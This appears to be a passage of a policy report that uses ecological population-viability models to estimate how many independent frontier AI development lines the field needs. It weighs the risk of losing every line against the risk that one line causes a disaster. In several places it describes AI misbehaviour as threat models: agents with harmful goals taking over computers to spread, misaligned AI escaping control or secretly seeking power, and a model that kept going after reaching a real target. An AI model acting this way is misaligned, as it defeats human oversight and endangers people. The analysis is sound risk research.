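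The ferret programme avoids this problem by using its captive population. If each empty site receives captive-bred ferrets at a rate m, regardless of how many wild sites are occupied, the balance becomes m(1 − p) = ep. The occupied share then settles at m/(m + e), which stays above zero even if failures are common. Based on the founding dates and average survival times in the 2019 assessment, ferret sites appear to have failed at a rate of about 6 percent a year (15 losses in roughly 260 site-years). At that rate, refilling 6 percent of the empty sites each year would keep half of all sites occupied. The failure rate would be higher without help, because biologists also sent 561 captive-born kits to nine of the surviving sites between 2009 and 2018.

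Landowners willing to host ferrets may be scarcer than ferrets to found new populations. Captive breeding produces 125 to 250 ferrets a year, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Recovery* (2016). "We can replace the ferrets," said Gober, of the recovery programme, who was more worried about running out of landowners.

### One large reserve or several small ones?

Each new population needs land, and the land might do more good as part of a bigger reserve. In 1975 Jared Diamond argued from studies of islands that one large reserve generally protects more species than several small ones with the same total area. Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele replied the next year that the same theory could favour several small reserves, since each might contain different species. Biologists call this the SLOSS debate, for "single large or several small".

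For a single species, the answer depends on how much more likely small populations are to die out and how often populations die out together. Splitting a population across several sites can improve the species' chance of survival, but splitting it too far can make that chance lower than with a single site. Suppose a population on one large site has a 5 percent chance of dying out from plague each year. Planners could instead divide the same land into three medium sites, each with an 8 percent annual chance of losing its population, or ten small ones, each with a 20 percent chance. If the populations die out independently and no site is restocked, the chance that at least one population lasts 20 years is 36 percent with the large site, 47 percent with the three medium ones and 11 percent with the ten small ones.

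If plague always hits all three medium sites together, and they fail separately in only 3 percent of years, their chance of survival drops to about 32 percent. The single large site is then the better choice.

The ferret records suggest that the size of a site matters. Sites added between 2008 and 2018 started with an average of 1,235 hectares, compared with 6,532 hectares for earlier ones. Those that failed lasted an average of 3.4 years, compared with 8 years for the earlier failures. Smaller size may not be the only reason they failed sooner, because plague also reached South Dakota's large ferret colonies in those years. Still, the number of sites kept rising after 2007 while the number of wild ferrets fell, so anyone counting only sites would have thought the species was doing better than it was.

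### Ecological models of AI and other catastrophes

Some researchers have begun to apply models like these to AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. The paper covers the risk from uses of AI, not how many developers would survive a run of failures.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider a population that people would want to stop from growing. They worry that AI agents with harmful goals might take over computers and use them to run more agents. As in Levins's model, the population grows only if additions outpace losses. If agents work separately, whether the population grows depends on how capable each agent is. If they work together, a larger group succeeds more often, so there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists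 call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

Crawley and Tanaka want to keep the number of agents below its critical size, which is the opposite of what a conservationist wants for a species. They recommend testing gradually larger groups under controlled conditions, because a safe result with a few agents may not hold for many. They call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast.

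Writers on human extinction have also used metapopulations. In his manuscript *Grand Futures*, Anders Sandberg models civilisations that collapse independently and resettle one another's territory, and together they can last far longer than any one of them. But in *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord doubts that settling other planets would do much about many of the main risks of the next century. A refuge also has to suit the threat. Strict borders might keep out a pandemic, but surviving a nuclear winter would take a food supply that doesn't need sunlight. Distance helps least against an intelligent opponent, such as a hostile AI, that can search for the refuges.

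### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Levins's model treats a resettled site as equal to the original. An AI developer that restarts from a competitor's open weights may restore service quickly, but its models can inherit the competitor's flaws. The ferret has a milder version of this problem because every new colony descends from the same seven founders. Measures that help developers restart quickly, such as publishing weights and methods, can also make the development lines more alike. Counting only active lines would show a full recovery even if every new line were a copy.

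Developers also respond to one another. A viability analysis usually treats a site's failure rate as a fixed input, and releasing ferrets in Arizona does not make a colony in Wyoming more likely to fail. But a new AI developer might take customers and investors from the others or push them to skip safety tests. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a year, so the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. If a fourth joins and the competition raises everyone's chance to 20 percent, the chance of losing all four is 0.16 percent, which makes total loss more likely than it was with three.

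Threats to AI developers can also be strategic. Unlike plague in a wild colony, a thief or a hostile government might single out the best-protected developer or wait until the guards are busy.

There is also much less evidence about how often AI development lines fail. The ferret programme can estimate a failure rate from 15 lost sites, and even that estimate is rough. None of the stoppages in 2026 ended a development line, so they can't be used to estimate a comparable rate of permanent loss.

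The most important difference is that a frontier AI line can do serious damage outside itself. A ferret colony can pass a disease to its neighbours, but the worst a new colony usually does is waste money and land. Conservation biologists therefore look for a minimum number of populations and rarely need a maximum.

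## Could more lines of development make a catastrophe more likely?

A maximum number of AI development lines makes sense if a single harmful line can cause a disaster that the others can neither prevent nor repair. Call the chance that a given line does this in a given year h. If the lines are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

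If h is 1 percent, the yearly risk is 1 percent with one line, 4.9 percent with five and 9.6 percent with ten. Over ten years at the same h, the risk is 9.6 percent with one line and 39.5 percent with five. (The 1 percent is an illustration.)

Each extra line also makes it less likely that the field loses every line, but this benefit shrinks quickly from one line to the next, while the added risk barely shrinks. Here the second line adds 0.99 percentage points of risk and the fifth adds 0.96.

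### The urn argument

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares having a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with having several competing ones. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Critics of the note have argued that more projects could make a catastrophe more likely, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn.

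In the critics' version, each new AGI is a ball drawn from an urn. Some balls are aligned, meaning that the AI pursues the aims its developers intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws. The critics expect attack to be easier than defence, so they think an aligned AI would give little protection against a misaligned one that somebody else draws three months later. They would therefore put as many aligned balls in the urn as possible and draw rarely. Competition makes both harder, because developers in a hurry cut corners and train more models.

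The number of chances for a catastrophe depends on how many risky models people build, which may differ from the number of companies. A single project that trained five such models would create five chances. The critics prefer a single project because it could inspect each model, use an aligned AI for safety research and wait before building the next model. It would lose that advantage if it didn't wait.

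### Why some people welcome similarity

On this view, it is lucky that the main developers use similar methods. They train the same type of neural network on much of the same internet text, with the same basic objective, so four developers run roughly one shared risk that the method is dangerous. If they each used a different method, one dangerous method would be enough for a disaster.

In the beta-factor model, with β now the shared part of each line's risk of being harmful, the chance that at least one of n lines is harmful is

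1 − (1 − βh)(1 − (1 − β)h)ⁿ

With five lines and h still at 1 percent, this gives:

| Shared part of the risk (β) | At least one line harmful | All five harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

As with the five hospitals, similarity between lines hardly changes the average number of failures but makes them happen together. If one harmful line is enough for a disaster, the bottom row is the safest. In that case, a developer with an unusual method adds more risk than one that copies the leaders, even if its models are weaker. If sound lines can contain a harmful one, the bottom row is the most dangerous, because in any year with a harmful line there are no sound lines to contain it.

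Similarity also lets safety researchers concentrate on one kind of system, but similar methods don't guarantee similar behaviour. In the Irregular incidents, some models stopped after reaching a real target, while another carried on.

### More attempts and more defenders

Hadshar has two replies to the urn argument. The first is that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. If each project has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a reliable method, the chance that at least one of five projects succeeds is 67 percent.

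This helps only if the successful project can get the others to follow. Davidson thinks a single responsible developer could do this, for example by publishing strong evidence that ordinary training produces AI that secretly seeks power. He expects such evidence would make every developer and regulator take the problem more seriously. The critics answer that companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and that customers have so far shown little interest in which developer is safer.

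Hadshar's second reply is that a misaligned AI is less dangerous among capable, aligned ones than it would be alone. To see how much this could matter, suppose each other line has an independent chance d of stopping a harmful one. For small h, the risk of a catastrophe is about

n × h × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹

This table uses h = 1 percent again:

| Lines | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
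| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

(The formula slightly overstates the risk. With five lines and d = 0, the exact figure is 4.9 percent.)

Going from n lines to n + 1 lowers the risk only if d is greater than 1/(n + 1). A second line must therefore stop a harmful one more than half the time to lower the risk, while a sixth line need only do so more than one time in six. The critics of multiple projects in effect assume a very low d, and Hadshar assumes a fairly high one.

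The true value probably depends on the kind of attack. A company can repair a software flaw for all its users with one update. A new pathogen is harder to defend against because making and distributing a vaccine may take months. The critics add that an attacker might not need to kill many people, because threatening a few decision-makers could be enough to take control. They also point out that the defences most likely to work, such as controlling who may use large computers, look a lot like centralisation.

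Davidson expects the benefit of a good developer to outweigh the harm from a bad one for the next few years. He accepts that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end civilisation. The table may also understate the risk with many lines, because it assumes that defenders fail independently. If the aligned models share a blind spot, a harmful AI that gets past one of them may get past them all.

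### When only the first line matters

Some researchers expect that the first line to reach a certain capability will decide the outcome, because its owner, or the AI itself, could then prevent anyone else from catching up. In a race between n equally good lines, each has a 1/n chance of arriving first and a chance h of being harmful. The total risk is

n × (1/n) × h = h

The risk is therefore the same with one line or ten, unless the lines differ in quality. If four careful developers have an h of 1 percent, a careless fifth has an h of 10 percent, and all five are equally likely to win, the risk is 2.8 percent. If the careless developer moves faster and wins half the time, the risk rises to 5.5 percent.

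The number of lines still matters if some may never reach the decisive capability. Suppose each line has an independent 50 percent chance of reaching it, and the first to do so has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. The risk is 5 percent with one line, 7.5 percent with two and 8.75 percent with three, and it can never exceed 10 percent. More lines may also bring the decisive moment forward and leave less time for safety research, which would raise h.

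It is unclear whether being first would matter so much. Epoch AI found that the median leader stays ahead for about seven weeks, so a typical lead would be decisive only if AI suddenly began improving extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research. Forethought suggests ways to prevent a leader from pulling far ahead. Governments could oversee its training, make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Selling weights would keep more developers near the frontier, but the buyers' models could inherit the leader's flaws.

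### How a race can reduce safety

The calculations so far treat h as fixed, but competition could raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how much safety competing teams would give up.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins the race to build the first powerful AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

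The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and there the lower safety costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

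s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses total safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. In a crowded race, each team is unlikely to win, so it gives up little by planning to be less safe if it wins.

What the teams know about each other also affects the risk. The following figures apply the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5:

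| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but five teams are safer than two when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also recommend reducing enmity between teams, for example by having them share discoveries or agree on common aims.

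The percentages are not forecasts. In this model, a team with no competitors would always choose total safety, which removes all risk. The model therefore leaves out honest mistakes by careful developers, which account for much of the danger of relying on a single project. It also leaves out regulators, customers who prefer safer products, and losing teams that help contain a disaster. Real developers don't always give up as much safety as competition would reward. For example, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November 2026 without waiting for OpenAI to do the same.

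### The unilateralist's curse

The number of developers can matter even if none of them is selfish. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take an action, the person who most overestimates its value tends to decide for everyone.

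In their model, N people each want to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Each estimates its value with an independent random error. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose several developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of similar models that are good at hacking. Publishing has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly publish 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes is 29 percent with two developers, about 50 percent with four, and 58 percent with five.

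The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula as harmful lines, but it is easier to solve because the developers disagree about a single action and can remove most of the danger by deciding together. If the five developers in the example took a majority vote and obeyed it, they would wrongly publish only 3 percent of the time. In the urn argument, each model carries its own risk, so building more of them adds risk even if the developers agree about everything.

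Developers who can't hold a vote could each demand a higher expected benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for actions whose true values average zero, where both the values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people could each act, and to 1 when four could.

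The same problem occurs in reverse when anyone can block an action. If publication had a true value of +1 and all five developers had to agree, they would wrongly reject it 58 percent of the time. A rule that lets any single developer or government stop a project can therefore prevent good decisions as well as bad ones.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not support their advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including group loyalty and the risk of losing their jobs or going to prison, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly hold back progress. It also argues that in areas such as weapons technology,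 the dangers are well known and well-meaning people acting alone are only a small part of the problem.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-developed the racing model, explains when the curse matters in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He points out that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful malaria drug to the next stage because later tests exist to find side effects. Armstrong is more worried about new technologies, badly regulated areas and disasters too rare for society to have prepared for. He writes that future AI falls into all three groups.

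The model also assumes that everyone aims for the common good. AI companies want revenue as well, which gives them another reason to release an AI system. A vote among the companies alone might therefore approve a release that most other people would reject.

### One Western project or several

A government could merge Western companies' AI projects, or close all but one, to prevent the companies from racing each other or making uncoordinated decisions. Forethought considers how this would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of model weights.

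A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, although its own teams might still compete. The benefit of having only one project could be small, because governments could also slow a race between several companies by regulating them. Competition has some safety benefits too, because it gives developers a reason to examine one another's models, publish safety research and offer customers products they can trust. For example, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover its own incidents.

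The effect on racing between the United States and China is harder to judge. A merged project could pool Western computing power, move further ahead and use its lead to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become more bureaucratic and less inventive. If leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, they could find it politically hard to pause even with a large lead.

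Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the concentration of power. A single project would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else might have access only to weaker ones. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if somebody had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also work closely with the government, so each would be less able to restrain the other. A government could limit the project's power with rules, but a future government could repeal them, whereas competitors would still exist after a change in policy.

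*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that defends having many centres of AI power, adds that a credible attempt at total control could provoke a war. Rival governments with nuclear weapons might attack before the project succeeded.

A single project has a security advantage because there are fewer targets to protect. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing the models of a single project. Three separate projects might each attract a weaker attack, with a one in three chance of success, but the thief would still succeed against at least one of them 70 percent of the time. However, a single national project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It could also grow very large. If three companies with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, spies would have more people to approach.

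Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging the projects would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. They also say they could be wrong, for example if governments can't regulate a race or protect several projects from theft, or if China has too little computing power to speed up.

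The most important objection concerns misalignment, which Davidson and Hadshar think has less than a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If AI escapes human control, it matters less how many people were meant to share that control. Someone who thinks this outcome is much more likely than they do could accept all their points about power and still prefer one project, as long as it would be more careful. Davidson and Hadshar reply that merging projects might not reduce the risk of losing control, because it could make the race with China worse.

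Another objection is that regulation strict enough to stop a race would be a form of centralisation, since one authority would decide who may train which models. Davidson prefers to use "centralisation" only when a single project does all the pretraining. The distinction matters for independence because five developers who need a licence from the same regulator can still have separate data, staff and models, although a mistake or abuse by the regulator could affect all five.

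### Coalitions and shared projects

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, lists three kinds of catastrophic risk from AI in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025): destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Fewer lines of development may help against weak actors but can make the concentration of power worse.

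In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) calls for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies to work on defences against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the laboratories, and the rules would forbid using the research for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their progress with one another and keep much of it secret from everyone else. If one of them produced a rogue AI, the others are meant to have aligned AIs at least as capable, and if one country stopped being a democracy, the rest could balance its power.

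In terms of the earlier models, Bengio hopes to reduce enmity and raise d, the chance that one line stops another. His plan would work best if attackers had no great advantage over equally capable defenders. But laboratories that shared their methods could end up with the same flaw. They could reduce this risk by sharing test results and warnings freely while still training separate models. Each laboratory would also give thieves another place to steal the shared secrets from.

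Bengio has kept pressing for international cooperation, urging Canada to join other democracies in building and regulating AI (Hemmadi, 2025). Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized countries to build a frontier line together, and cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Their plan would give the American and Chinese developers another competitor, which could reduce the concentration of power but might intensify the race.

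Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite. Several democracies would share control of one project and ban frontier training outside it. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

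The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

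If it is technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, so that nobody could use them without the consent of six. If each country had an independent 5 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the AI, the chance that at least six would do so is about one in a million. The real chance would be higher because these countries are close allies. A government might also find a way to seize a working copy from a data centre on its own territory.

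The note tentatively ranks this project above the realistic alternatives because it would restrain any one country more than an American government project would, and reduce racing more than regulated private companies would. A project under the United Nations might have more legitimacy but would be harder to set up. The main risks the note identifies are slow or incompetent decisions and the abuse of concentrated power.

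This design separates the owners but not necessarily the technology. It protects well against capture by a single government. If the project used only one development line, however, a hidden defect in its model could reach every member country, and one founder could cause a stoppage by using a shutdown switch. The note leaves open how many companies would do the work, so the project could reduce the risk from a hidden defect by paying two or three companies to train separate models.

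Davidson and Hadshar mention two other compromises. In one, a central project would do only pretraining and safety tests, then give many companies access to a model nearly as good as its best, which they could adapt and sell. This would spread commercial power, but all the companies would inherit any flaw in the shared base. In the other, several companies would keep their own lines but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body could limit the number of risky training runs while leaving several independent lines in place, as long as it didn't push all the companies towards the same methods.

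## How many independent lines would frontier AI need?

No published study appears to specify how many independent lines frontier AI would need. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. Forethought asks whether the West should have one project or several, but does not address how many there should be if several.

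*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to giving a maximum number of lines. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. A firm that drops out still suffers if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Turning this threshold into a number of real companies would require knowing how dangerous AGI is and how much it is worth to the winner.

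The Pentagon, as a customer, has come closest to setting a minimum. In May 2026, its head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, said the US military would never again be "single-threaded" on one AI model, as Defense One (2026) reports. The military had relied on Anthropic for its classified systems, and connecting another model took too much work to be done quickly. That reasoning supports having at least two suppliers. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports new deals with eight developers, but these include Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell other developers' models. Two months earlier, Michael had argued that the four frontier models were largely interchangeable, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This makes a lost model easier to replace, but such similar models may also share mistakes.

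The U.S. Code's *Policy regarding assured access to space* directs the president to sustain at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can carry national security satellites, but it sets no target probability. For years the two families were Atlas V and Delta IV. They had the same operator from 2006 and used versions of the same upper-stage engine. When that engine underperformed on a Delta IV in October 2012, the next Atlas V launch had to wait for the investigation.

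### A viability rule for AI

Without a published number, the best option is to calculate one from stated assumptions, as conservation biologists do for rare animals. The calculation for AI needs five inputs: what must survive, for how long, with what probability, how often development lines fail, and how quickly new ones replace them.

The simplest version requires at least one line to survive T years with probability P, when each line has a yearly chance q of permanent loss. If lines fail independently and nobody replaces them, the number needed is

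n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)

rounded up. With a 10 percent yearly loss over ten years, a single line has a 35 percent chance of surviving (0.9¹⁰) and a 65 percent chance of being lost. Seven lines are then all lost with a probability of 0.65⁷, or about 5 percent. So seven lines give a 95 percent chance that at least one remains, and eleven give 99 percent. For a 95 percent chance that at least two remain, so that nobody has a monopoly, the field needs twelve.

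The loss rate changes the answer more than anything else:

| Yearly loss per line | 95% chance that one remains | 99% chance that one remains | 95% chance that two remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| 20% | 27 | 41 | 43 |

The period matters too. At a 10 percent yearly loss, four lines are enough for five years, but 20 years would take 24.

The number of lines needed also rises if the surviving line has to be trustworthy. If each line has an independent 50 percent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that a given line is both trustworthy and still running after ten years is 17 percent. The field would then need 16 lines for a 95 percent chance of still having at least one trustworthy line after ten years.

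All these inputs are illustrative, including the 10 percent. The eight developers whose suppliers this report compared earlier have all stayed in business for the past three years, which makes 24 line-years without a permanent loss. Even with a yearly loss rate of 12 percent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no losses over that many line-years. The list also leaves out companies that failed. Inflection AI, for example, had trained a model close to the frontier when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. tmychow writes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that dozens of frontier laboratories have risen and fallen in three years. That claim must rest on a much looser definition of "frontier", and calculating a loss rate from it would require a count of the laboratories that survived.

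### Events that end every line

The rule assumes that lines fail independently. If a war or another event could end every line at once, the chance that at least one line survives is the rule's result multiplied by the chance that no such event happens. If such an event has a 1 percent chance each year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, and adding more lines can't raise the chance of survival above that.

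With this added risk, seven lines have an 85.9 percent chance of leaving a survivor, and eleven have an 89.6 percent chance. Halving the yearly risk of the shared event to 0.5 percent would raise the chance for seven lines to 90.4 percent, which is also the most that adding lines could achieve if the risk stayed at 1 percent. No number of lines can reach 95 percent unless the shared risk is below about 0.51 percent a year.

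### Replacing lost lines

Refounding lowers the number of lines needed at the start. In the next table, every running line still has a 10 percent chance of being lost each year, and each empty place has a fixed yearly chance of getting a new line. The field fails if any year ends with no line running. The target is again a 95 percent chance that the field lasts ten years.

| Yearly chance of filling an empty place | Average wait for a replacement | Lines needed at the start |
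|---|---|---|
| 0% | No replacement | 7 |
| 10% | 10 years | 5 |
| 25% | 4 years | 4 |
| 50% | 2 years | 3 |

Some start-ups reached the frontier within two or three years. DeepSeek took about 18 months from its founding in 2023 to the release of R1, xAI took about two years to reach Grok 3, and Anthropic took about three to reach Claude 3. But DeepSeek's parent company already owned a large stock of chips, and many other start-ups never reached the frontier, so the average wait for a replacement could easily be four years or more.

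Starting again is also getting more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate that xAI spent $480 million training Grok 4 in 2025, including hardware and electricity but not staff. They assume that the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year, so it would reach $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A company that started in 2026 and took two years to catch up would have to match the 2028 run, which would cost nearly six times as much as the 2026 run.

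Their estimate may be too low. They mention that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and repeat a warning from Epoch AI, which supplied some of their data, that the method has significant limitations.

A replacement could arrive much sooner if it took over the lost developer's staff and data centres, or if it built on a surviving developer's open weights, though it would then risk inheriting their flaws. Refounding would not raise the 90.4 percent ceiling if the shared event destroyed what people would need to start again.

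### Balancing loss against disaster

A survival target alone can only ever favour more lines. To find a best number, the rule has to count the danger that each line brings. One way is to choose the n that makes this total as small as possible:

aⁿ + w(1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)

Here a is the chance of losing a given line over the chosen period, and h is the chance that the line causes a disaster in that period. A disaster would be w times as bad as losing every line. The table shows the total when a is 0.2.

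| Lines | h = 0.01, w = 1 | h = 0.01, w = 10 | h = 0.001, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.300 | 0.2010 |
| 2 | 0.0599 | **0.239** | 0.0420 |
| 3 | **0.0377** | 0.305 | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 0.0410 | 0.396 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 0.0493 | 0.490 | **0.0053** |
| 6 | 0.0586 | 0.585 | 0.0060 |

The best number of lines is three in the first case, two in the second and five in the third. In the first case, the third line cuts the chance of losing everything by 3.2 percentage points and adds about 1 point of danger. The fourth cuts that chance by only 0.6 points and adds about as much danger as the third.

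The best number of lines depends heavily on the weight w. With a at 0.2 and h at 0.01, it is two for a weight of 10, one for a weight between about 16 and 80, and zero for a weight above 80. Somebody who believes that a disaster could mean human extinction might choose a weight far above 80, and would then want nobody to build frontier AI until h is much lower. A higher chance of losing each line raises the best number. If a is 0.65, as in the ten-year example, the best number for h = 0.01 and w = 1 is nine.

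This formula also leaves out the possibility that other lines stop a harmful one. If each other line had an independent 30 percent chance of stopping it, both risks would keep falling after the third line and there would be no maximum.

The least known input is h, because no frontier model has caused a disaster of this kind from which to estimate it. The chance that one line could stop another's harmful model is almost as uncertain. The weight w is a value judgement, so more data would not settle it. The loss rate is poorly known too, but each year adds evidence about it.

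### When a new line makes the others less safe

A new competitor might raise h for every line, as in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. If there are two lines with h at 1 percent, a = 0.2 and w = 1, a third is worth adding only if every line's h then stays below about 1.8 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how this could happen in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory eliminates what all of them could gain.

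A month's delay gives safety research more time, so it can reduce the danger. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows because each laboratory counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. The second grows because there are more competitors to take the prize from. In Gan's example, the threshold is 5.0 percent a month with two laboratories, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

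The chance of a catastrophe is then 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. It stops rising at four because the laboratories are already devoting all the computing power they can to capability research. These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at the speed he assumed.

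The increase comes entirely from racing, because in this version the total danger at any given speed is the same for two laboratories as for five. Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Laboratories may then race less as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each one added, from one to five.

A rule that set one speed for all three laboratories would cut the risk from 75 to 6 percent, far more than removing one laboratory would. If governments could enforce such a rule, the case for having fewer lines would be much weaker. Gan's model leaves out the value of extra lines as backups, so it can't show the best number of lines by itself.

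Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed, but that the type of entrant matters. In their model, according to the University of Chicago, a public project designed to put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful. Below the critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources can also reduce the danger, because each can then do more safety work. The researchers therefore consider limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

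### How many lines exist today?

The number of lines needed depends on the kind of failure they are meant to protect against. The first column of numbers below covers the eleven developers that this report has described as near the frontier, and the second covers only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Counted by | Near the frontier | Leaders only | A failure that makes this count matter |
|---|---|---|---|
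| Owner | 11 | 3 | Bankruptcy or a bad management decision |
| Descent | 8 to 11 | 3 | A flaw inherited from Claude |
| Advanced-chip manufacturing | 2 at most | 1 | The loss of TSMC |
| Owner's country | 3 | 1 | A government order |

Counting by descent gives eleven independent lines if no other developer has trained on Claude's answers. It gives eight if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have done so, as Anthropic alleges, because all three could then share Claude's flaws. The number could be lower still, because not every developer discloses which models it learned from.

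Grouped by chip manufacturing, the eleven lines form two groups only if the Chinese lines could continue on chips made in China. The Chinese lines that have disclosed their hardware have also relied on chips from TSMC. Six of the eleven lines are American, four are Chinese, and one, Mistral, is French.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts all the "notable" models developed in 2024 by country. A model qualifies if, for example, it cost more than $1 million to train or has over 1,000 citations, so a country can have many notable models without having a frontier line.

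Eleven owners are more than the seven needed for one survivor in the ten-year example, but one fewer than the twelve needed for two. There is only a 72 percent chance that at least one of the three leaders would survive. But the other eight could replace them, and could probably reach the frontier sooner than a new company.

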